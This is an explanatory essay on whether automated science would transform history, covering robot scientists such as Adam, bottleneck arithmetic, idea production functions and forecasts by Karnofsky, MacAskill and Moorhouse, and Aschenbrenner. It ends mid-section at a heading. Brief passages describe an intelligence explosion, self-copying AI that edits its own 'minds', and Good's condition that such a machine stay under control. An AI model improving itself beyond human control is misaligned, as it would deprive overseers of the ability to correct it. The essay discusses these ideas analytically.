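# Automated scientific discovery: whether it would transform human history, and what the claim assumes about the bottlenecks of research

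## What automated science means, and how one slow step limits the whole

Automated science is research in which machines do the work that scientists do now, from choosing a question to interpreting the result. Attempts at it date back to the 1960s. During that decade and the next, a Stanford group around the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wrote DENDRAL, a program that analysed readings from a mass spectrometer (an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass). A related program, Meta-DENDRAL, grew out of plans for the Viking probes to Mars, which would be too far away for any chemist to help. OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* recounts that the computers of the day could not do the job.

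Machines now do many parts of research, and some writers expect them to do all of it eventually. These writers argue that a shortage of capable minds holds discovery back, so machines that could do a scientist's job would change human life more than any earlier invention. Others reply that research is mostly limited by steps that more thinking can't speed up, such as experiments and clinical trials. Much of the disagreement is about which steps the machines do and how much of the total time the remaining steps take.

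### The steps of a discovery

A small discovery about baker's yeast can serve as the example. Yeast makes an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction) called 2-aminoadipate transaminase. Biologists knew the enzyme existed, but not which gene carries the instructions for it. Ross King and his colleagues found out using a robotic laboratory called Adam, which King describes in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*. The path from question to use has roughly eight steps.

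1. Choosing a question. King's group picked the "orphan" enzymes of yeast, those with no known gene, in an area of biology that lends itself to automation. This is thought, though funders and colleagues have a say in it too.
2. Forming a hypothesis. Adam's software looked for genes in other organisms that make the same enzyme, found one in the brown rat, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Three genes turned up. This is thought.
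3. Designing the experiment. The software selected three strains of yeast, each lacking one of the three genes, and chemicals from the enzyme's reaction to grow them in. This is thought as well.
4. Running it. Robot arms and incubators grew the strains for several days while instruments recorded how much light passed through the cultures. This is physical, and yeast grows at its own pace.
5. Interpreting the result. Removing one of these genes changes growth only slightly, so the software needed machine-learning methods to tell a real difference from noise. Thought again.
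6. Checking by others. King's group redid the experiments by hand and confirmed all three genes. Two years after publication, as far as King knew, no outside laboratory had tried to reproduce Adam's results. Checking is physical work, and it is institutional as well, since somebody has to think it worth the time and money.
7. Development. The reaction is a possible target for antifungal drugs. To get a drug out of it, chemists would have to find a molecule that blocks the enzyme and then test it in cells, in animals and in patients. Most of the time here goes on physical work.
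8. Adoption. A regulator has to approve the drug, a factory has to make it and doctors have to prescribe it. This is mainly institutional.

Institutional steps can be slow for non-scientific reasons, which automating research would not remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The key US meeting on its emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

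Some of the thinking steps are also harder to automate than others. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, list four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or scattered inputs, heavy computation, demanding hardware, and a goal that nobody can state exactly. Choosing a question is hard to automate because of its inputs, which include colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements. The choice also depends on what a society needs, so Musslick and colleagues doubt that people should hand it over completely even if they could. Physical work is hard to automate because of the hardware it requires. Engineers have long found movement and perception, which come easily to people, harder to build than reasoning (Moravec's paradox), and a robot needs far more skill to make an invasive brain recording than to handle a tray of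 yeast.

### Three things that share the name

People use "automated science" to mean tools that do one step of research, systems that run a whole research cycle within a narrow field, or machines that would replace the researcher. These differ so much that evidence about one may be of little use in judging another.

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, is a tool for one step of research. So was BACON, a series of programs that Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and colleagues wrote from the late 1970s on. In *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, Langley reported that a few simple rules for spotting constant values and trends in data were enough to recover laws such as Ohm's law, the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

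Kepler's law shows how little machinery this takes. Let D be a planet's distance from the Sun and T the time it needs to go round. When two quantities rise together, the program tries their ratio; when one rises as the other falls, it tries their product; when something stays constant, it reports a law. D and T rise together, so the program forms D/T. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/T, which rises. Now D/T falls while D²/T rises, so it multiplies those, and D³/T² comes out the same for every planet. (Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth and takes 11.86 years. The cube of the one and the square of the other are both about 141.)

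But Kepler had no table of D and T. As *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out, he had lists of the planets' positions in the sky as seen from Earth at different times, and he had to guess that distance and period were the variables to look at. BACON started with those variables and had only to find the relation between them. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave fourteen people the same numbers without saying what they stood for. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. BACON did automate a real step of discovery, but Kepler's achievement is remarkable because of the earlier step of choosing the variables.

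Adam is one of the systems that close the loop. Its software formed hypotheses, chose experiments, had the robots run them, and used the results in the next round. It reached 20 conclusions about which genes code for which enzymes. King's group checked these against sources Adam's software did not have and against their own new experiments. Twelve were new to science, seven were already known and one appeared to be wrong. People had chosen the field of study and supplied a logical model of yeast metabolism and a freezer holding a complete collection of yeast strains. A technician had to step in when the hardware or software broke down, which happened often. King grants that critics have some justification for seeing Adam as an assistant rather than an independent scientist, but says the cycle of hypothesis and test needed no human thought or labour once it was running. A later robot, Eve,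 applied the same cycle to the early stages of drug discovery. According to Musslick and colleagues, its most significant finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial compound common in toothpaste, may help against malaria.

A machine that replaces the researcher would not need a person to supply the field, the model or the freezer. The writer Holden Karnofsky uses the name PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that could do essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology.

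The OECD essay ranks automated science on a scale from zero to five, borrowed from the scale for self-driving cars. At Level Two, a machine fully handles one important part of the discovery cycle. At Level Four, it runs the whole cycle but still depends on people for its starting information. The essay puts robot scientists such as Adam at this level. Level Five needs no human at all. The boundaries between levels are blurry, and the essay files theorem-proving programs under both Three and Four and gives AlphaFold 2 no definite level. The gap between Four and Five still matters a great deal, because the steps that people do at Level Four may limit the speed of the whole process.

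### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose that the steps of a project follow one another, and that machines speed up some of them and leave the rest alone. Let p be the share of the project's elapsed time that the faster steps take up today, and s the factor by which they get faster. The untouched steps still need 1 − p of the old time, and the others now need p/s. The whole project therefore takes (1 − p) + p/s of the time it used to take, and

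$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when extra processors can speed up only part of it.

Take a ten-year project with six years of thought and four of experiment, so that p is 0.6, and let machines do the thinking.

| Thought gets faster by a factor of | The project takes | Overall speed-up |
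|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 years | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 years | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.06 years | 2.46 |
| any number, however large | just over 4 years | never above 2.5 |

The project's speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of its time spent thinking. Thinking ten times faster already brings it close to that limit, and making thought instantaneous would save only about seven more months. To finish the ten-year project in one year, the work that doesn't speed up must take no more than a tenth of the current total, and even that would require instantaneous thought. If thought became a hundred times faster, the experiments, which now take four years, would have to fit into eleven months.

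When thinking is faster, speeding up experiments also shortens the project by a larger proportion. At today's pace of thinking, halving the time for experiments cuts the project from ten years to eight. Once thinking is ten times faster, experiments take up 87% of the project's time, and the same halving cuts it from 4.6 years to 2.6.

The share p counts elapsed time, not hours of work. If a biologist thinks about her next paper while her cultures grow, a machine that did this thinking in a second would not produce the experiment's result any sooner. The share also differs by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, much less.

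The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that their number is fixed, so there are two ways to raise the ceiling. One is to run slow steps in parallel. Suppose the four years of experiment are eight experiments of six months each. If none needs another's result, a laboratory with enough equipment can run all eight at once, and the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 20. If each result determines the next experiment, extra equipment does not help.

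The other way to raise the ceiling is to need fewer slow steps. If better reasoning could pick two experiments that settle what used to take eight, the experiments would take one year and the ceiling would be ten. The robot Adam did a little of both. It could start about 1,000 combinations of yeast strain and growth medium a day, which then grew side by side for days. Its software gave every hypothesis a probability and every experiment a cost, and looked for the series of experiments that would eliminate all hypotheses but one at the lowest expected cost. Sometimes a single experiment gave evidence about many hypotheses. King reports that this strategy solved problems faster and more cheaply than running the cheapest experiment each time. Yeast is an easy case because the experiments are small, take days, and don't require recruiting patients.

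### More researchers, less progress from each

The formula is about how long one project takes. A world with a thousand times as many researchers could also run a thousand times as many projects side by side, each as slow as before, and still make far more discoveries a year. Economists of growth look at research in this way. They mostly leave the order of the steps aside and relate the total effort that goes in to the technology that comes out, with an equation they call the idea production function. In words, the growth rate of technology equals a constant, times research effort raised to one power, times the level of technology already reached raised to a negative power. In symbols:

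$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha \, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital), and Ȧ/A is its growth rate. S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way, for instance by unknowingly working on the same thing, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β is above zero if the easy ideas are found first and the remaining ones are harder to find, which they call "fishing out".

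MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort makes technology advance only about thirty times faster. They set β at 2.4, so by the time the level of technology has doubled, a given effort produces growth at less than a fifth of the earlier rate. Effort therefore has to rise 4% a year to keep technology growing at 1.25% a year. Making technology grow ten times as fast immediately would take about 21.5 times today's effort, and effort would then have to rise 40% a year to maintain that pace.

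The best-known evidence for fishing out comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. Its main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density has grown by about 35% a year throughout, so each researcher now contributes less than an eighteenth as much to that growth as one did then.

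The exact number depends on whose research is counted. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) get a factor of 8 with their most conservative count of the industry's spending between 1971 and 2014, and 26 with a broad one. They also find that research productivity for crop yields has fallen by about 5% a year. For the United States economy as a whole, they find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The economist Matt Clancy, who reviews this literature, cites work that finds the same pattern among firms in Germany and, more steeply, in China. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, he also describes exceptions, such as long periods when cotton and wheat yields kept growing steadily with a roughly constant research effort.

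One objection is that the studies measure yields, while much crop research aims at resistance to pests or drought, so they understate what the researchers achieved. Clancy accepts this, but notes that research effort on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, depending on how it is counted. For research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83% to 95%, which he finds hard to believe.

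Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, pose a more serious challenge. Bloom and colleagues infer from growth that ideas have become scarce, without observing ideas directly. Fort and colleagues count patents for all private employers in the United States from 1977 to 2021, and find that patents per dollar of research have gone up. They also find that the link between a firm's new patents and its later growth has not weakened. The part of growth that patents do not account for has declined, and they mention market structure and regulation among the possible causes of such a decline. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, likewise find that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, while its results also went out of date faster.

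Nobody in this dispute denies the raw pattern. In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed about flat. They also concede that patents cover only some ideas and may miss the ones that matter most for growth. Their argument seems weaker against the Moore's Law figure, which measures output in transistors per chip rather than a firm's sales. It is still unclear what causes the pattern in whole economies, and the answer affects what machine researchers could do. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is a great many more researchers, which AI could supply. If something other than a shortage of ideas holds growth down, more researchers would help less.

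S also reflects more than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing firms' research spending by the wage of skilled workers. The result is in units of people, but the money also paid for instruments and materials. When effort on chips rose 18-fold, the laboratories grew along with the staff. A millionfold increase in machine researchers with the same number of laboratories would not be a millionfold increase in S as economists have measured it, and the historical record offers little evidence of what it would achieve.

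### What would count as transforming history

Most writers who claim that automated science would transform history use the same standard for what counts as transformative. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the Agricultural or the Industrial Revolution. He chose these two because in his view they permanently changed the nature of civilisation, and because new technologies and ideas, the products of human intelligence, largely drove both.

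Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one with several ways to qualify. One is AI that could do the work of the majority of today's full-time jobs. Another is AI that could, unaided, perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other technology that people then widely credit as the main driver of such a transition. The systems need not actually work alone, and he thought that human scientists might make even faster progress alongside them. They also need not match people at everything, since a few important fields of science could be enough.

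To meet this standard, somebody has to develop discoveries into technology, and enough people have to adopt it for the way they live to change. The number of discoveries is therefore not the test, and the last two steps on the list count as much as the first six. A cure for one major disease would do great good but still fall well short of the standard.

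## The case that automated science would be the largest change in human history

The idea that machines could take over invention dates from about the same time as DENDRAL. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep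 it under control".

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, a forecast that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. The forecast failed, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. Its weak point is the step from one improvement to an explosion. The machine can by definition design a better machine, but improvements may not keep coming quickly, because each may be harder to find than the last.

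In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959, to show that a technology can speed up research on itself without improving explosively. The copier saved researchers trips to the library, including the researchers at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier. This kind of feedback loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI software would meet that condition once AI does the research on AI.

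### Minds that can be copied

Later versions of the argument don't require a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, as Good's does. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky argues that this century could be the most important in history even without artificial general intelligence. He thinks a narrower technology would be enough, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA has to cover all the human work that advances science and technology, but it could be useless at everything else. It also doesn't have to be a single system. Karnofsky expects it to emerge gradually from many systems, each with its own commercial purpose, until together they can do all the research work that used to require people.

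Karnofsky argues in *The Duplicator* (2021) that these machines matter so much because they are minds that can be copied. He illustrates this with a device from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes an instant copy of whoever steps inside. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could follow up all the ideas she has no time for. Other copies could become physicists or computer scientists and work with her. The larger effect would be on economic growth.

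In standard growth models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy and nearly everything else that isn't labour) and productivity. People supply both the labour and the ideas that raise productivity. Karnofsky argues that for most of history this created a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported more children, and more people had more ideas. Models that include this loop predict, under plausible assumptions, that growth keeps getting faster.

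During the demographic transition, people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output then raised incomes but no longer increased the population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Karnofsky acknowledges an open debate about how well the accelerating pattern fits the past 5,000 years of data.

He gives a small numerical example of what copying would do. A hundred people produce 100 units of resources a year, it takes ten units to make one more copy of a person, and productivity rises by 5% a year. The population grows by 10% in the first year. In the second year each person produces 1.05 units and a copy still takes ten, so the population grows by 10.5%. After fifty years it more than doubles every year. His spreadsheet eventually fails because the numbers get too large, while a version with a steadily growing population runs for about a thousand years. Growth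 accelerates because each person produces more while a copy takes the same resources to make. The example doesn't need ideas to come faster, since productivity rises at the same 5% throughout.

PASTA would restore the loop much faster than having more children could. The systems could copy themselves, sometimes only temporarily, and run the copies at different speeds. They might also edit their own "minds" to become better researchers. But Karnofsky thinks that even without such edits, the systems could set off explosive progress if they were only as good as people at making more such systems.

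In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Work that today's systems can do only at great expense would become cheap and widely available, even if no better system ever appeared. The saving would be smaller if useful research needed ever larger models, which Genewein and colleagues also consider possible.

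Leopold Aschenbrenner narrows the requirement further in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks automating AI research alone would be enough to start the loop. AI research involves reading papers, coming up with ideas, writing code to test them and interpreting the results, all on a computer, so automating it would not require robots or patients. The much more capable systems that resulted could then work on robotics and the other sciences. The chapter opens with Good's passage about the last invention but omits his condition about control.

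### Why steady growth cannot last

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that economic growth of a few percent a year, though familiar, is very unusual and can't continue for long on the scale of human history. He is responding to the intuition that explosive growth, meaning growth many times faster than any the world has sustained so far, is unlikely because it is so far from what people are used to.

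He calculates that if the world economy grew at 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years, it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Farming civilisations have already existed for longer than 8,200 years.

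Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving the quality of life without using more material. Karnofsky addresses this objection in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Even in the original essay, he doesn't rule out such an economy, but he says it would require far more change in how people live than all of history has brought so far, so it would not be business as usual either.

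If steady growth has to end, it can end in stagnation, collapse or explosive growth that reaches its limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for about 250 years at most. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely outcome, because growth has mostly sped up over the last several thousand years. He sees a similar pattern in scientific discovery. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins four million years ago, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the time after 1500. Karnofsky acknowledges that such books may favour the recent past.

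The arithmetic seems right, but it shows only that steady growth must end at some point in the next several thousand years. Growth could slow gradually rather than explode, and nothing unusual need happen in this century or the next ten. The reason to expect an explosion is the long acceleration in growth, which by Karnofsky's own account stopped a few hundred years ago, when the feedback loop between ideas and population broke. The case for an explosion therefore depends on whether machines can repair that loop. The arithmetic is still enough to answer the easy objection that a forecast is absurd merely because it departs from the growth rates of the last two centuries.

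### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their estimate of the acceleration by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they use 4%. When they wrote, in 2025, the research effort that AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying the roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability by the roughly 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running models. Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% they use for human research effort.

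Such growth makes little difference at first, because the machines' contribution is small. It matters once the machines contribute as much as all human researchers do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity and think is likely within two decades. From then on, total research effort grows almost as fast as the machines' contribution.

Their conservative scenario for the decade after parity assumes that research effort grows fivefold a year rather than 25-fold. Training runs have stopped growing because power is short, and AI doesn't speed up its own software in a feedback loop. Algorithms still get 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing power for running models doubles. Over the decade, research effort grows about ten million-fold. (One passage gives ten billion-fold for the case in which computing stops scaling, but the calculation uses ten million.) Genewein and colleagues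 estimate that effective computing power, which counts better chips, more chips and better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they call that estimate conservative. The fivefold figure therefore already allows for a considerable slowdown.

The rest of the calculation uses the idea production function from the previous section, with λ = 0.75 for researchers getting in each other's way and β = 2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. When effort grows at a steady rate, technology settles at the growth rate at which the extra effort just offsets the extra difficulty. With effort growing at 4% a year, that rate is

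$$g_A = \frac{\lambda \, g_S}{\beta} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.04}{2.4} = 0.0125$$

or 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as the ordinary pace of progress.

Then they let effort grow fivefold a year instead and solve the equation numerically. After ten years, technology stands at about 50 times its starting level. At the ordinary pace, a 50-fold improvement takes ln 50 / 0.0125, or about 313 years. They therefore claim that even the conservative scenario would bring more than three hundred years of progress in a decade.

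The factor of 50 is a little high. Calculating in whole-year steps gives about 49, with effort jumping fivefold at the start of each year (including the first) and the growth rate of technology then staying fixed until the next. But ideas also get harder to find during the year. Solving the equation continuously, with effort rising smoothly from its starting level, gives a factor of about 33, or 280 years of ordinary progress. The first four years bring only about 47 of those years, and after that technology grows by nearly 65% a year.

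Compressing a single century of progress into a decade would take far less effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to double every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years. If it rises smoothly, it would have to grow by about 120% a year, or some 2,700-fold in total. Both figures are far below ten million, and the argument depends on this wide margin. If a century's progress had been compressed into the decade from 1925, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have happened that year, and people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929.

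### The premises and what they take for granted

Written out as premises, the case looks like this.

1. Discovery is slow mainly because capable minds are scarce.
2. Machines will be able to do everything that people now do in research, and people can copy those machines cheaply.
3. Ideas get harder to find, but the extra effort will be so large that discovery speeds up many times over anyway.
4. Experiments, equipment and institutions will not take away most of the gain.
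5. Discoveries will become technologies that enough people use for their way of life to change.

If all five hold, automated science would be at least as large a change as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, and probably larger, because it would do in years what took them centuries or generations.

The scarcity of minds is the easiest of these premises to believe. Karnofsky points out that the people with the rarest skills are always overbooked, while crowds of others work to save their time. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that few would deny that more researchers produce more research, all else being equal. But the premise is true only if minds are the main thing research lacks. The historical record can't show this, because laboratories grew along with their staff. Fort and colleagues' findings count against it if they hold up.

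The word "everything" in the second premise matters. Aschenbrenner concedes that if machines do 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits the pace, and that the last tenth of an AI researcher's work could be especially hard to automate. He guesses that this would cause a delay of only a couple of years. Karnofsky sketches how machines might learn the whole job. Some would learn to write papers or design manufacturing processes from records of people doing so. Others would learn to judge a paper's originality from its later citations, and could then train the ones that write. This assumes that good research leaves evidence from which machines can learn to recognise it, but citations reflect what other scientists noticed, which isn't always what was true or important.

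The calculation also depends on a version of this assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure machine effort by how many human researchers would make the same contribution, so at parity the machines add as much as a second population of human scientists would. The machines could reach parity by doing a few steps of research extraordinarily well and the others badly. A tenfold increase in machines would then add more of the work that is already plentiful, and would not contribute as much as a tenfold increase in human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the two increases as equal, because they let effort grow in line with the number of AI researchers. They call that assumption reasonable, but say there is room for disagreement.

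The calculation already includes diminishing returns to research effort, and some evidence suggests that it exaggerates them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of what looks like researchers duplicating each other's work is really a fall in their average ability. The most able people go into research first, so a growing profession has to draw on less able ones. Copies of a machine are all equally able, so λ might be closer to one for machines, and progress might be faster.

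On the other hand, a power of 0.75 may be much too optimistic for very large increases in effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose a growing population of researchers first takes on the tasks that are easiest to do side by side. Eventually there is almost nothing useful left for another researcher to do, because everybody is waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. The growth rate of technology then rises only with the logarithm of effort:

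$$g_A = \theta \, \ln S$$

They choose the units so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as in the original equation, and leave out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises the growth rate of technology to 19.6% a year, about thirteen times the 1.5% they use as the ordinary rate here. The economy reaches this rate only at the end of the ten years. Technology grows about seven times as fast as usual on average, so the decade brings 70 years of progress rather than more than a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the case no longer seems clear on this version, especially once the model again assumes that ideas get harder to find. With the same β of 2.4 as before, the decade brings only about 40 years of progress.

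Past research can't settle what a ten-million-fold rise in research effort would produce. Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States cover only a 23-fold rise over more than eighty years, so any estimate would depend more on the curve chosen to extrapolate from the data than on the measurements themselves.

For experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into two inputs, cognitive labour C and everything physical P:

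$$S = C^{0.7} \, P^{0.3}$$

They take the exponent 0.7 from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If the physical side doesn't grow at all, cognitive labour has to increase about 80-fold to make technology grow ten times as fast at once, compared with 21.5-fold when cognitive labour was the only input. To sustain a given pace, it has to grow about 43% faster than in that simpler case. They round this up to a further factor of ten, so a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in effort rather than a 1,000-fold one. That is still far below a ten-million-fold increase. Even with no extra laboratories for ten years, the conservative scenario still gives about 170 years of progress under these assumptions.

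| Assumption about the ten years after parity | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| Effort rises fivefold a year, worked out in whole-year steps | over 300 |
| Effort rises smoothly, fivefold a year | 280 |
| Smooth rise, nothing physical grows | 170 |
| Logarithmic returns, ideas get no harder | 70 |
| Logarithmic returns, ideas get harder (β = 2.4) | 40 |

The figure of 170 years depends on the form of the equation. Because the equation multiplies powers of C and P together, more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, and there is no ceiling on how much thinking alone can speed up research. The formula for a project with slow steps does have a ceiling, since no amount of thinking gets the ten-year example below four years. Many economists dispute whether research as a whole has such a ceiling, and changing the share of spending in the equation wouldn't settle that.

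Besides the equation, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They admit in a note that the average can mislead, because a field that becomes very productive may shrink as a share of the economy. They also argue that thought would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of work to designing the best possible experiment and analysing its data. On their account, more money would go into equipment, and people directed by AI scientists could run many more experiments until robots took over. A machine could also become expert in many fields at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

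The point about better experiments is the most convincing of these, since they could reduce the number of slow steps research needs. How much they would reduce it is less clear. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, automated AI researchers increase research effort about a millionfold, while the computing power for their experiments stays limited. He expects progress to be about ten times faster. With λ at 0.75, a millionfold increase would make progress more than 30,000 times faster until ideas became harder to find. Aschenbrenner calls his tenfold figure conservative, but his allowance for so large a loss is significant because he is an enthusiastic supporter and experiments in his field need only computers.

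The last premise is that discoveries reach the world. The equation partly assumes this, because A stands for productivity, which rises only when firms and households use an invention. Turning research effort directly into productivity means assuming that development and adoption keep up. That assumption may be harmless when technology improves by 1.25% a year, but at 65% a year, factories would have to replace their equipment almost as soon as they had installed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for lags of a few years before extra research has an effect, and say these would delay a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it.

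They also expect the physical economy to speed up, in what they call an industrial explosion. So far, the supply of workers has limited how far machines can multiply, because machines need people to work with them. If robots could do nearly all skilled work, robots and factories could build more robots and factories. They estimate how fast this could happen by comparing what a robot costs with what its work is worth. In a manual job that pays $50,000 a year, a robot could work almost around the clock, about five times an employee's hours, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in under six months, and its owner could buy another.

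That estimate assumes a robot that can do the job, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect the research boom itself to fix this, since controlling a robot is largely a software problem, but they expect the early stages to be gradual because people would have to build the first capable robots. Planning permission could also slow things down, though in their view a country that waived it would soon have most of the world's industry. The last premise therefore depends largely on the earlier ones. If research sped up enormously, some of the obstacles to using its results would probably shrink, but faster discoveries alone would not change a regulator's schedule or a patient's willingness to try a new drug.

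Genewein and colleagues give a more cautious version of the conclusion. They doubt that the arrival of human-level AI would be one great step, and think it may be better described as a series of transformative changes, as AI leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. They also say that self-reinforcing growth meets friction in any finite system and eventually slows, following an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when the slowdown would come. Even an intelligence well beyond the human level, they add, would not be omnipotent, and might never cure ageing, for example. The change could still be the largest in history despite these limits. But they are a reason not to treat the speed of discovery as the only unknown, since some of the things people hope for may be impossible at any speed.

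### Whether the definition contains the conclusion

Karnofsky defines PASTA as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Someone could object that this definition assumes the conclusion, because a system that didn't speed up science would lack something needed to do so and therefore wouldn't be PASTA. One can say much the same about Good, whose machine designs better machines because he defined it as better than people at every intellectual task.

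The reply is that the definition sets a threshold but leaves open whether anyone will reach it. A vaccine that protects everybody from malaria for life would, by definition, end malaria, but the idea is still useful because it lets us ask whether such a vaccine is possible, how close current ones come and what it would be worth. Karnofsky uses PASTA in this way. He devotes the following posts in his series to arguing that it will more likely than not arrive this century, which the definition alone can't establish.

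This seems a good answer about the arrival of PASTA, but a weaker one about how much faster science would become, because the definition has two readings. On one reading, PASTA takes over only the activities of people. Yeast still grows at the same rate, and a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Such a system could fully meet the definition and shorten the previous section's ten-year project only to four years. On the other reading, PASTA must make science much faster, including by finding ways around slow experiments. That guarantees the acceleration but makes the threshold far harder to reach, and whether it can be reached at all depends on biology and physics as well as on AI. Evidence that machines are getting better at scientists' work would then not be enough to show that PASTA is near.

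Karnofsky's phrase "human activities" fits the first reading better. If that reading is right, the acceleration doesn't follow from the definition, and he still needs the premises about diminishing returns and experiments. The definition also doesn't specify cost or timing. If the last tenth of research work took fifty years to automate, the growth rate might never jump. And if the systems cost as much to run as a scientist earns, they would add few researchers, even if they could do everything a scientist does.

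## The view that intelligence speeds science up greatly, but within limits

People who hold the middle position expect AI to make research about ten times faster, though they accept that even a perfect machine scientist would have to wait for yeast to grow. The fullest statement of this view is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei, a former researcher in biology and neuroscience, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a large financial interest in people expecting great things from AI. He acknowledges that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk about the technology's benefits.

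The essay assumes that "powerful AI" exists and asks what would happen in the next five to ten years. By powerful AI, Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory robots or human technicians. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

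### How much being smarter helps

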